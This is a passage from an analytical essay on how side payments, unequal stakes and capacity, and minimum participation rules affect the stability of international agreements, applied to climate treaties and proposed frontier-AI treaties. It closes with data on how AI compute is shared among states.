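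Colmer's payoffs for that best coalition show where the older rules go wrong. Its members earn 1,311 together, and their free-rider payoffs total 1,285, which leaves a surplus of 26. The table shows how each rule would divide the 1,311. The optimal rule gives each member its free-rider payoff plus a quarter of the surplus.

| State | Free-rider payoff | Nash | Chander-Tulkens | Shapley | Optimal rule |
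|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 287 | 299 | 271 | 308 | 293.5 |
| 3 | 103 | 208 | 70 | 113 | 109.5 |
| 4 | 639 | 521 | 736 | 607 | 645.5 |
| 5 | 256 | 283 | 233 | 283 | 262.5 |

State 4 has the highest stakes, so it would do very well outside the coalition if the others kept contributing. The Nash rule and the Shapley value give it too little, and it leaves. The Chander-Tulkens rule gives it a large share because of its high stakes, but then each of the other three gets less than it would outside. All three rules wrongly start from what each state gets with no agreement, which is 348 for State 4. A state deciding whether to leave should instead consider what it would get by free-riding on the other three, which is 639 for State 4.

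Colmer found these five states by searching random values for cases in which the Shapley value fails, so the test shows that the older rules can fail but not how often. Chander and Tulkens chose their starting point because they worked in a tradition in which one departure dissolves the whole agreement. A state that expects this would compare membership with no agreement at all.

Colmer sees the free choice of shares as a way to make an agreement fairer without weakening it, but a small surplus limits that choice. In this coalition, the members' free-rider payoffs take up 98 per cent of the total, so negotiators could allot only the remaining 26 freely.

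### Why unequal stakes help

Finus and McGinty worked out the surplus for any pattern of stakes and capacity in a game where states first decide whether to join the coalition and then how much to contribute. The result is easiest to follow by considering how the capacity of one member, *k*, affects the coalition.

By leaving, *k* would make the same net saving as a member of a pair, with the other members' combined stakes in place of the partner's:

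$$\frac{b^2}{2c\,\beta_k}\Big(\sum_{j \ne k}\alpha_j\Big)^2$$

But the capacity of *k* also gives the other members a reason to stay. If member *j* left, *k* would cut its contribution, which would cost *j* an amount $(b^2/c)\,\alpha_j^2/\beta_k$, again as in a pair. Adding these losses over all the other members, subtracting the saving that tempts *k*, and then summing over every *k* in the coalition gives the surplus:

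$$\sigma(S) = \frac{b^2}{c}\sum_{k \in S}\frac{1}{\beta_k}\Big[\sum_{j \ne k}\alpha_j^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{j \ne k}\alpha_j\Big)^2\Big]$$

The bracket is zero or more exactly when the Herfindahl index of the other members' stakes, which is the sum of their squared shares of their combined stakes, is at least one half. The index equals 1 if one of them has all the stakes, one half if two share them equally, and one third if three do.

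If the index is at least one half for every member, the coalition holds whatever the members' capacities are. If it is lower for some members, their brackets are negative, and the coalition holds only if the positive brackets outweigh them, with each bracket counted in proportion to its member's capacity.

Unequal capacity on its own therefore does not enlarge a coalition. If $m$ members have equal stakes, the others' index is $1/(m-1)$ for each of them, which is at least one half only when $m \le 3$. Capacity multiplies each bracket but cannot change its sign. A state with more capacity gives the others more reason to stay, but the amount it saves by leaving rises in the same proportion.

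Finus and McGinty explain the result through the gains that only members enjoy. Outsiders benefit from a coalition's contributions as much as members do, but only members benefit from the savings when the work is divided so that it costs less in total. Without an agreement, states with equal stakes all stop at the same marginal cost, even if their capacities differ, so shifting work between them would save nothing. If stakes are unequal, the last unit costs a high-stakes state far more than another unit would cost a low-stakes state, so a coalition can save a lot by moving work from the first to the second.

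In Finus and McGinty's example, one state has 0.65 of the world's stakes, another has 0.30, and the remaining 0.05 is spread over any number of others. The index of the other states' stakes is at least 0.73 for the first state, 0.86 for the second, and 0.51 for any of the rest. So payments can hold the grand coalition together, however many states there are and whatever their capacities.

The example has little margin on the last of these figures. If the two large states had 0.60 and 0.35 and many tiny states shared the rest, the index for a tiny state would be about 0.48. The coalition would then hold only if the tiny states' combined capacity were small enough.

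A single state can also hold a coalition together. Suppose one of ten states has 90 per cent of the stakes and the other nine share the rest equally. The dominant state's bracket is negative because the others' stakes are spread over nine states, and tiny because those stakes are small. By the formula, the grand coalition fails only if the dominant state has more than about 745 times the capacity of each of the others. Finus and McGinty show that when all members have equal capacity, one state with about 71 per cent of the stakes is enough to hold together a coalition of any size.

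In this model, a pair's surplus is always positive and the surplus of any three states is never negative, so with payments a stable coalition has at least three members. Payments can keep together a trio with unequal capacity, which would otherwise lose a member.

Side payments make the greatest difference when the states with high stakes have low capacity. Without payments, fewer than three states stay in the coalition, but payments can hold together a grand coalition of all the states if the stakes are concentrated enough.

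Colmer measured the effect of different kinds of inequality among seven states. At first, all seven had stakes of 100 and a cost slope of 100. Colmer then spread one or both of these values evenly from 10 to 190, in steps of 30. The table gives the share of the payoff gap that the best stable coalition closes, with the coalition's size in brackets.

| What differs among the seven states | Without payments | With payments |
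|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Capacity only | 2% (2) | 46% (3) |
| Stakes only | 12% (2) | 40% (4) |
| Both, with high stakes and high capacity together | 11% (2) | 58% (4) |
| Both, with high stakes and low capacity together | 2% (2) | 59% (4) |

When states differ only in capacity, the coalition still has three members, consistent with the formula, but it achieves almost twice as much as three equal states would. Payments let any three states form a coalition, including the three that can contribute most. Without payments, the only stable coalition is the two states with the least capacity. So stakes determine how many states payments can keep in a coalition, while capacity strongly affects what those states achieve.

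These percentages are for the best of several stable coalitions. Nothing in the theory ensures that governments would settle on that one.

### Tradable permits as the means of payment

In McGinty's model, members make the payments by trading pollution permits. For example, an agreement might oblige state A to cut 100 units of emissions and state B to cut 20. A's marginal cost rises from zero by 2 with each unit it cuts, and B's by 1. The cheapest way to cut 120 units in total is for A to cut 40 and B to cut 80, since both then have a marginal cost of 80. So A cuts 40 units itself and buys permits for the other 60 from B at 80 each. A pays B 4,800 and saves 8,400 on its own cuts. B spends an extra 3,000 on cuts.

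The members can set the size of the payment by choosing how to divide the obligations, without writing any transfer into the treaty. If the agreement had required 90 from A and 30 from B, the actual cuts would have been the same, but A would have bought only 50 permits.

In McGinty's model, a coalition is stable when its members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what they would each get by leaving. Each member receives what it would get by leaving, plus a share of the surplus set by a rule based on benefit-cost ratios. McGinty simulated 20 unequal states with a benefit-cost ratio of one and found that stable coalitions could close 47 per cent of the gap in emissions between no cooperation and full cooperation, against 5 per cent for equal states. The unequal states also gained 72 per cent of the difference in payoff, against 9 per cent for equal states. The payoff percentages are higher than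 the emissions percentages because the first cuts are the cheapest and bring the largest net gain.

These results count against the paradox of cooperation, since McGinty obtained them in a case where full cooperation would bring large gains. They are not directly comparable with Finus and McGinty's results, because McGinty's simulations evidently use a different payoff function. If each unit of contribution has a constant benefit, the ratio of benefits to costs does not affect stability, and three out of 20 equal states close only 1.6 per cent of the gap in contributions and 3 per cent of the gap in payoff. The results for unequal and equal states differ greatly in both models, although the percentages depend on the payoff function.

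Part of the gain comes from assigning the work to the states that can do it cheaply. *Harmonic Cost Sharing* (Heyen and McGinty, June 2026) shows how large this saving is when costs rise with the square of contributions. If every state contributes the same amount, the total cost depends on the arithmetic mean of the cost slopes. If the states divide the same total in the cheapest way, it depends on the harmonic mean, which is the number of states divided by the sum of their capacities (the reciprocals of their cost slopes).

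Suppose two states with marginal cost slopes of 1 and 4 together contribute 10 units. They would spend 62.5 if each contributed 5, but only 40 if the first contributed 8 and the second 2, a saving of 36 per cent. This is the percentage by which the harmonic mean of the slopes (1.6) falls below their arithmetic mean (2.5), and it grows as the slopes become more unequal.

Heyen and McGinty also propose payments that add up to zero and leave every state with the same cost. In the example, the first state spends 32 and the second 8, so the second would pay the first 12. They present this as a way to reconcile low total cost with fairness in environmental agreements.

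Splitting costs equally does not guarantee a stable coalition, because a state with low stakes may be unwilling to bear an equal share. In the three-state example at the start of this section, equal shares would charge each state about 50. The two states with low stakes would get benefits of only 4 each, so they would leave. Equal shares can hold a coalition together only if every member still gets at least its free-rider payoff.

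### Buying members that add little

Payments can also produce a large coalition that is nearly useless. Diamantoudi and colleagues showed this in a model with two types of country, one of which suffers more from pollution. Without payments, no stable coalition had more than two members. With payments, and equal numbers of each type, one or two of the countries that suffer more can bring in every country of the other type.

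The difference in sensitivity has to be very large. In one set of simulations, an agreement between one sensitive country and ten others required the sensitive country to suffer about 21 times as much from extra pollution as the others. The ratio rose to about 203 with two sensitive countries and ten others, and to more than 36,000 with two sensitive countries and a hundred others.

A coalition with three sensitive countries was never stable. Finus and McGinty's formula accounts for this, although it assumes constant benefits per unit. If three members have equally high stakes, the index is at most one third when calculated for any other member, because the stakes are split at least three ways, and at most one half when calculated for a sensitive member. The formula also gives a required ratio of about 202 for the agreement with two sensitive countries and ten others, almost the same as in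 the simulations.

The enlarged coalitions reduce emissions very little. With a hundred countries of each type, total emissions are 199.69 when two sensitive countries cooperate without payments. Adding all hundred less sensitive countries lowers emissions to 199.10. Full cooperation would lower them to about 154 by the model's formula, so expanding the coalition to 102 countries closes only about 1.3 per cent of the gap.

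The hundred countries that join for payment add capacity but have almost nothing at stake, so they hardly raise what each member contributes, and 98 of the hundred countries that care are still outside. If the stakes belonged to two countries instead of a hundred, a coalition that included both would already take most of the harm into account, and the payments would add capacity to act on it.

### When some states dislike what others want

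So far every state has wanted more of the public good, at least mildly, but states can disagree about whether more of it is good. For example, some might want to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, while others want to stop them. Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, model a good that each state wants at a different level. A state that thinks the level is too high can put effort into lowering it.

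In the simplest example, one state prefers a level of 1, the other prefers −1, and the level is 0 if neither acts. Without an agreement, each pushes with a force of 1 in its own direction, so the level stays at 0 and each gets a payoff of −½ because of the wasted effort. With an agreement, neither pushes, the level is still 0, and both payoffs are 0.

Ansink and Weikard find that the grand coalition is stable unless the states' preferences are almost identical. For three states, a standard deviation of about 16 per cent of the average preferred level is enough for stability, and the required spread falls as the number of states rises. If preferences are closer than this, all the states push in the same direction and free-riding returns.

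The result assumes that members can make side payments to one another, and that they will always arrange these to stabilise the coalition if the surplus is large enough. In an example with four states that prefer levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the level settles at 2 when there is no agreement, so the second state gets its favourite outcome without doing anything. In the grand coalition the level rises to 2.35 and the second state has to contribute. Its payoff before any transfer is 0.76, but it would get 0.87 by leaving, so the other members have to compensate it to keep it in the coalition.

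Every state in the model also has the same costs, full information and only one period to act. Ansink and Weikard acknowledge that wasteful contests can still occur under other assumptions. Their finding is therefore favourable to cooperation among opponents, provided they are willing to pay each other.

### Would rivals pay each other?

The main objection to everything in this section is that states may not keep their promises. In the game that Diamantoudi and colleagues use, countries choose their emissions before any transfers are made, so the model has to assume that the countries that promised to pay are committed to doing so. A government that has already got the cuts it wanted would save money by breaking its promise, and no court could make it pay. The receiving state might also take the money and then leave, or secretly carry on with what it had promised to stop.

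Some of the doubt about whether states will keep promises to pay applies to the whole theory. The basic game also assumes that members deliver the contributions they agreed on, and models only whether they would prefer to be outside the coalition. A promise to pay is no harder to believe than a promise to make a burdensome contribution, and payment is usually easier to observe. The payer could also split the payment into instalments and release each one when the receiver has visibly done its part. If either side stopped, it would lose the other's next instalment or contribution.

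Rivalry raises a harder problem, because a payment that strengthens an adversary harms the payer by more than the amount paid. The models leave this out, since each state in them cares only about its own payoff. But the surplus indicates how much of this extra harm a coalition can bear. In the three-state example at the start of this section, the paying state can afford 284 and the other two need 146, so the coalition would survive even if the payer counted every 100 it handed over as a loss of 194. In Colmer's best coalition, state 4 can afford 586 and the other three need 560, so the coalition would fall apart if state 4 counted every 100 it handed over as a loss of more than about 105.

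Payment in kind can reduce the cost of a side payment if the thing transferred is worth more to the receiver than to the giver, as access to a market or a technology can be. In an agreement on frontier AI, the payment might be computing power for harmless uses or the results of safety research, though a rival could use either for the kind of development that the agreement restrains.

Another answer is to build the payment into unequal obligations. *The Role of Emissions Trading and Permit Allocation in International Climate Agreements* (Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube, 2014) models this for climate change with two types of country. Northern countries gain more from each unit of emissions cuts than southern ones, and would face higher marginal costs if they met their obligations entirely at home. A rule outside the negotiations fixes each type's obligation in advance, and coalition members trade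 permits. Northern countries meet part of their obligations by buying permits from the South, and these purchases serve as the side payment.

Northern countries join if the permit price is no higher than what one more unit of cuts is worth to them. Southern countries join only if the price covers their extra work, which means it must exceed the marginal cost of meeting their obligation by at least as much as that cost exceeds their own benefit from a unit of cuts. When both conditions hold, large coalitions are stable and can include every country.

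Barrett concluded in a 2001 paper that side payments do not increase cooperation when all countries decide at the same time whether to sign. Jakob and colleagues attribute the difference to the members' obligations. In Barrett's model, a new member increases the others' obligations and therefore their incentive to leave, whereas fixed obligations stay the same as countries join. Diamantoudi and colleagues also cite work from 2008 in which the order of joining changes the outcome. In that work, a few developed countries first form a small stable coalition and then use payments to bring in the rest.

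Fixed obligations have a drawback, because members no longer take account of each other's benefits. Each northern country will buy cuts only until the price equals its own gain. Suppose that a unit of cuts is worth 4 to a northern country and 1 to a southern one, and that each country's marginal cost rises by 1 with every unit it cuts. With one country of each type, total cuts would be 5 without an agreement, at most 8 with one, and 10 under full cooperation. With ten of each type, the figures would be 50, 80 and 1,000. The agreement closes 60 per cent of the gap between no agreement and full cooperation in the first case, and about 3 per cent in the second. Jakob and colleagues therefore suggest that this kind of agreement suits negotiations among a small number of major emitters.

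It also matters who sets the obligations. Jakob and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Carsten Helm in which each country chooses its own permit allowance. Countries that care less about the environment choose larger allowances when they can sell them, and total cuts may go up or down. To prevent this, an agreement has to fix the allowances by a rule that the sellers cannot change. Yet Jakob and colleagues warn that the allocations that secure full participation may conflict with basic ideas of fairness, which makes such a rule harder for governments to accept.

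## Pivotal states: counting members or counting capability

Jakob and colleagues advise negotiating among a few major emitters. This would make little sense if all states were equal, because three of 195 equal states would hold only about 1.5 per cent of the world's capacity to contribute. When states differ in capacity, the number of members is a poor guide to how much an agreement covers. In Finus and McGinty's ten-state example, the two large states hold 99.7 per cent of the capacity. Each is a pivotal state, meaning that an agreement cannot achieve its purpose without it.

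### Two measures of size

In the contribution game, each member contributes its capacity times the coalition's combined stakes. Under full cooperation, it would contribute its capacity times the whole world's stakes. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{members' contributions}}{\text{world's contributions under full cooperation}} = \text{members' share of stakes} \times \text{members' share of capacity}$$

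A coalition of three among 195 equal states therefore provides about 0.02 per cent of what full cooperation would provide, while the two large states in the ten-state example provide 84 per cent. States outside the coalition add what they would have contributed without it.

A coalition's capacity limits how much it can contribute, and its stakes determine how much of that it provides. By the formula, a pair with nine tenths of the world's capacity would provide 81 per cent of the full amount if it also had nine tenths of the stakes, but only 36 per cent if it had four tenths. These are model results, not estimates for any real pair of states, and they assume that contributions simply add up, as cuts in carbon dioxide do.

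### When one state or a few will act

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) asked when a group will provide itself with a public good. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it even if that member has to bear the whole cost.

In the earlier example of a cut that costs 100 and brings 30 states a total benefit of 300, no state acts if they share the benefit equally. If one state gets 40 per cent of the benefit, it receives 120 and makes the cut alone. A state will act alone whenever its share of the benefit exceeds the ratio of cost to total benefit, which is one third here. Olson assumed that members care only about their own costs and benefits, that nobody can exclude others from the good, and that no separate reward or penalty encourages members to contribute.

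Even a privileged group gets too little of the good. In the contribution game, a state with 40 per cent of the stakes contributes 40 per cent of what it would if it counted everyone's benefit.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to military alliances. It assumed that nations act in their own interest and that an alliance's security is at least partly a public good for its members. It follows that allies spend too little in total and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. Data from NATO and the United Nations supported both conclusions. In 1964 the United States spent about 9 per cent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent less than 2 per cent.

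The contribution game gives the same pattern. Suppose one state has half of the world's stakes and half of its capacity, and ten others each have a twentieth of both. The large state is ten times the size of each small one, but with no agreement it contributes 100 times as much and bears 1,000 times the cost.

The evidence that small allies free-ride is weaker than the theory suggests. Portugal spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence in the same period because it was still holding on to its colonies, and that spending had little to do with NATO's security. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. The study compared changes in military spending with each ally's share of the alliance's economy and found little evidence that small members free-ride.

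Thomas Schelling, another economist, extended the idea from one actor to several. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), he considered identical people who each choose between two actions, and whose payoffs depend only on how many choose each one. He looked for the smallest number of people, *k*, who would gain by cooperating even if everyone else took advantage of them. Olson's privileged group is the case where *k* is one.

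If a cut costs the state making it 95 and brings each of 30 equal states 10, nine states that cut lose 5 each and ten gain 5 each, so *k* is ten. An agreement among ten is self-enforcing because if one state left, the other nine would lose money by cutting and would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 5. Each member is therefore pivotal and has a reason to stay. An eleventh state has no such reason to join, since its cut would cost it 95 and bring it only 10 more.

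When states are unequal, *k* depends on which states are in the group. Suppose two of the 30 states each get 30 per cent of the benefit from every cut and the other 28 share the rest equally. If both large states make the cut, each gains 85, though neither would make the cut alone. Without them, a group would need 23 of the other 28 states to gain.

Hegemonic stability theory, which dates from the 1970s, holds that an open and stable world economy needs one dominant state to maintain it. The historian Charles Kindleberger had blamed the depth of the 1930s depression on the lack of such a state. In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal replied that the theory assumes the benefit at issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. If several large states can cooperate, the decline of the dominant one may leave the world better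 off.

The contribution game can illustrate Snidal's point. Suppose a dominant state has 60 per cent of the world's stakes and capacity, and the rest belongs to many small states that contribute almost nothing. The dominant state alone provides 36 per cent of what full cooperation would. If it declines to 45 per cent and a second state rises to 35 per cent, the two acting separately provide about 33 per cent, slightly less than before. As a coalition they provide 64 per cent, and their stakes and capacities are close enough that neither gains by leaving, even without side payments.

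The outcome after a decline therefore depends on whether the large states cooperate, which is harder if they are rivals. However, Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, noted that relatively large actors have more incentive than small ones both to provide collective goods and to organise their provision.

### The power to block

A state that others need can also refuse to take part. Treaties often make this power explicit through a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement binds no state until enough have joined. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, note that almost all international environmental agreements have one.

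With equal states, the rule can solve the free-rider problem. If the treaty in Barrett's example takes effect only when all ten countries join, one refusal leaves everyone with no agreement, so nobody gains by staying out. But if one country did refuse, the other nine would do better to go ahead without it, so they would want to rewrite the rule. The rule works only if each country believes the others would not rewrite it. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) gives another reason for such rules, uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A state that ratifies under such a rule does not risk being bound alone.

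When states are unequal, a rule that all must join may not be enough to persuade them to join. In the three-state example from the discussion of side payments, each of the two high-capacity states gets −71.0 as an unpaid member of the grand coalition and 0.07 if there is no agreement. Even with the rule, each would need a payment of at least 71.1 to join, slightly less than the 73.0 it would need without the rule.

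But the rule ensures that payments can always hold the grand coalition together. Full cooperation gives the world at least as high a total payoff as no agreement, so there is always enough to compensate every state that would otherwise refuse. This fits Weikard and colleagues' conclusion that a full-participation requirement would be efficient. The rule also gives each state a veto, so in the three-state example any one state could hold up a total gain of 146.0 and demand most of it for signing.

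States also bargain over the rule. Weikard and colleagues find equilibria in which the rule lets at least one country free-ride, because that country had some bargaining power when the states negotiated the threshold. Suppose four states hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of world capacity. A threshold of 80 per cent lets the third state stay out if the other three join, but a threshold of 85 per cent does not, so the third state will press for the lower figure.

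Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, found preferences of this kind in a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations. Delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to take effect without their signature. Small countries with little bargaining power wanted treaties to require many members, and industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters.

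A threshold that leaves some states free to stay out may also seem unfair to those who must join. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) let players in a laboratory experiment vote on a membership requirement. The mechanism worked very well when efficiency required everyone to join. When efficiency required only some players to join, players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that concerns about equity may be the reason. An agreement between two large states could meet the same objection, since it would leave everyone else outside.

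Li, Fujita and Zhang (2024), in *Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule*, apply the threshold to states that pay instead of states that join. In their model, states with high stakes and steep costs vote on how many of them must become "supporters", who stay outside the agreement and pay all the other states to join. If too few volunteer, nobody pays, so each supporter is pivotal. In simulations, greater inequality in benefits led to fewer supporters, a larger agreement and bigger relative gains. Inequality in costs rarely changed the agreement's size but raised the gains. The scheme depends on supporters keeping their promise to pay. Li and colleagues think states would keep it to protect their reputations, though they consider it unreasonable to expect every state to commit to emission cuts.

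Minimum participation rules usually determine when a treaty enters into force, not what happens when members leave. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. Once the treaty is in force, a member considering withdrawal can again expect the others to continue without it, so the ordinary test of internal stability applies.

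### What real treaties require

Real entry-into-force clauses count states, measure their share of the problem, or name them.

| Treaty | Number of states | Further condition | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 65 | None | April 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | 11 | Two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances | January 1989 |
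| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 55 | Industrialised states with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | February 2005 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 43 | Must include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom | March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 | Every state on a named list of 44 | Not in force |

A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications gives no large state a veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect 180 days after its 65th ratification, which came from Hungary in 1996. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had not yet ratified. The United States ratified four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia about six months after.

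When a treaty can enter into force only if its ratifiers hold a set share of some total, any state that holds more than the remainder can block it. To block the Montreal Protocol, a state needed more than a third of world consumption. To block Kyoto, it needed more than 45 per cent of the industrialised states' emissions. No state had that much, so the United States, with 36.1 per cent, could not block the treaty alone.

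The United States' refusal in 2001 left the other states with only 63.9 per cent of emissions, so Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could now block the treaty. Russia used this position to get more in return for ratifying. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia would speed up ratification.

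The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the 1996 negotiations ratify it, so each of them has a veto. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, yet after thirty years it is still not in force. Kyoto's clause, by contrast, let that treaty proceed without the largest emitter in its group.

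The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a middle course. To enter into force, it required ratification by three named nuclear powers and forty other states. China and France also had nuclear weapons but were not named, and they did not join until 1992.

### What drafts for AI require

A treaty between two states has a full-participation rule by default. Diallo notes that bilateral treaties typically take effect when the last state submits its signature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit frontier AI. START was to run for fifteen years, and either party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

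*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for a larger coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of all large clusters of AI chips. According to its commentary, no agreement would be viable unless both countries joined.

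The draft's closing articles, where treaties usually put their entry-into-force clause, set no numerical threshold. The draft secures the two countries' position through its governing body, an Executive Council that initially has only those two as members. The Council makes new decisions by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Amendments take effect for every party once the Council agrees. Inspectors from both countries must also give written approval for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. So the agreement could hardly function without both countries.

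Theory offers some support for such vetoes. Macé and Treibich (2017) studied unions that countries join voluntarily in *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints*. Weighting votes by stakes would be efficient, but they find that countries with the least incentive to participate should get extra weight. When nobody can enforce the union's decisions, giving some countries a veto can make cooperation easier. By that reasoning, a veto should go to the states most likely to walk away, which may not be the most capable ones.

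Scher and colleagues do not think two members are enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest actor caught up, probably within a couple of years. The formula that multiplies shares of stakes and capacity is a poor guide here because it assumes that contributions add up. If a single developer could cause the catastrophe, restraint by states with nine tenths of the world's computing power would not make up for a lack of restraint in a state with enough of the rest to build the system.

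For the same reason, a clause like the Montreal Protocol's might fail for AI. If the United States and its partners held more than two thirds of the world's AI chips, a two-thirds threshold would let the treaty take effect without China.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a narrower treaty. It would require audits of AI models above a computing threshold, and governments would have to halt development if their AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. They write that the treaty would need to include the United States and China to be effective, but their list of provisions has no entry-into-force clause to ensure this. A clause naming both countries would let either one ratify first without being bound before the other is, but it would also let either one keep the treaty from taking effect. Any other state named in the clause,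 such as one that makes advanced chips, could also block the treaty.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes terms meant to deter withdrawal after the agreement has taken effect. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other parties may use force as a last resort if it resumes dangerous development. The two Council members could probably carry out that threat against a small state. If one of them left, the other would have to enforce these terms against the only state of comparable capability.

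## How capability and concern are distributed among states

Which states an agreement needs depends on each state's capacity and stakes, both of which the models take as given. Researchers have published many figures that approximate capacity, most of them about AI chips. Nobody has measured stakes, so the evidence for them is what governments have said and done and what their citizens tell pollsters.

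Even the chip figures are only a stand-in for capacity. A state with many chips has a lot of frontier development to hold back, but how quickly the burden of restraint would grow also depends on what that development earns and what the state fears from its rivals.

### Compute by country

As of May 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for a dataset of 500 systems.

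Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports, includes an estimate from October 2026 based on customs records. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The older figure for the two countries combined, 90 per cent, covers only clusters that researchers could identify, while the newer one follows the chips themselves, so the drop to 82 per cent does not mean that they lost ground.

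The American share of recent purchases is even larger. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which reports on the same data, puts it at 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, two thirds of the stock is less than a year old, so a country's share of all chips soon approaches its share of new ones.

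States other than the United States and China hold little of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5 per cent today. It forecasts that in 2031, measured by the power the chips draw, the United States will have a little under 70 per cent, China about 15, Europe about 5, and the rest of the world about 11.

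From these shares, the Herfindahl index for compute in May 2025 is 0.75² + 0.15² = 0.585, plus at most 0.01 for the remaining tenth.

| Measure | United States | China | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 0.59 |
| Compute added since 2022, by destination | 72% | 10% | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Compute added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | – | at least 0.61 |
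| Forecast for 2031, by power | just under 70% | 15% | about 0.5 |

The range in the second row depends on how other states divide the remaining 18 per cent. If 195 holders had equal shares, the index would be 0.005.

The index is a poor guide to whether there is one dominant holder or two. Two equal holders would have an index of 0.5, close to every figure in the table, but the real distribution is much more lopsided. The United States alone accounts for 0.56 of the 0.585 in the first row, and the index would be nearly the same whether China's share were 5 or 20 per cent. The index also measures the concentration of capacity, whereas the test for whether side payments can hold a coalition together uses the concentration of stakes.

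Forecasts of the gap between the two countries differ widely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute from the large American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027, then by 2030 either rises to 17 to 1 or falls to 5 to 1, depending on how many chips China can make. China's capacity is therefore partly a result of American policy, whereas the models treat each state's capacity as fixed.

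### What the national shares leave out

A country's share of AI chips can be measured by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Epoch AI lists the planned Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi under the United Arab Emirates, but its owner is Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture.

China's share of AI compute looks smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 per cent then, according to Epoch AI. That is a ratio of about 13 to 1, without counting other American owners.

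The ownership figure leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. With a world stock of about 20 million units, the median would raise China's share from about 5 to about 8 per cent, and the range would put it between about 6.5 and 13 per cent. These percentages are rough because they combine separate estimates.

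As Epoch AI defines it, even the smuggling estimate covers only chips that entered China, not computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Rhodium Group reports that in November 2026, days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres.

The choice of unit matters as much. By 何's account of the Epoch data, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their performance, because it relies on weaker chips. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 per cent of AI compute by power and about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, since Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work. A negotiator could honestly cite any of these figures, so a treaty that sets a threshold by share of compute would have to specify the unit.

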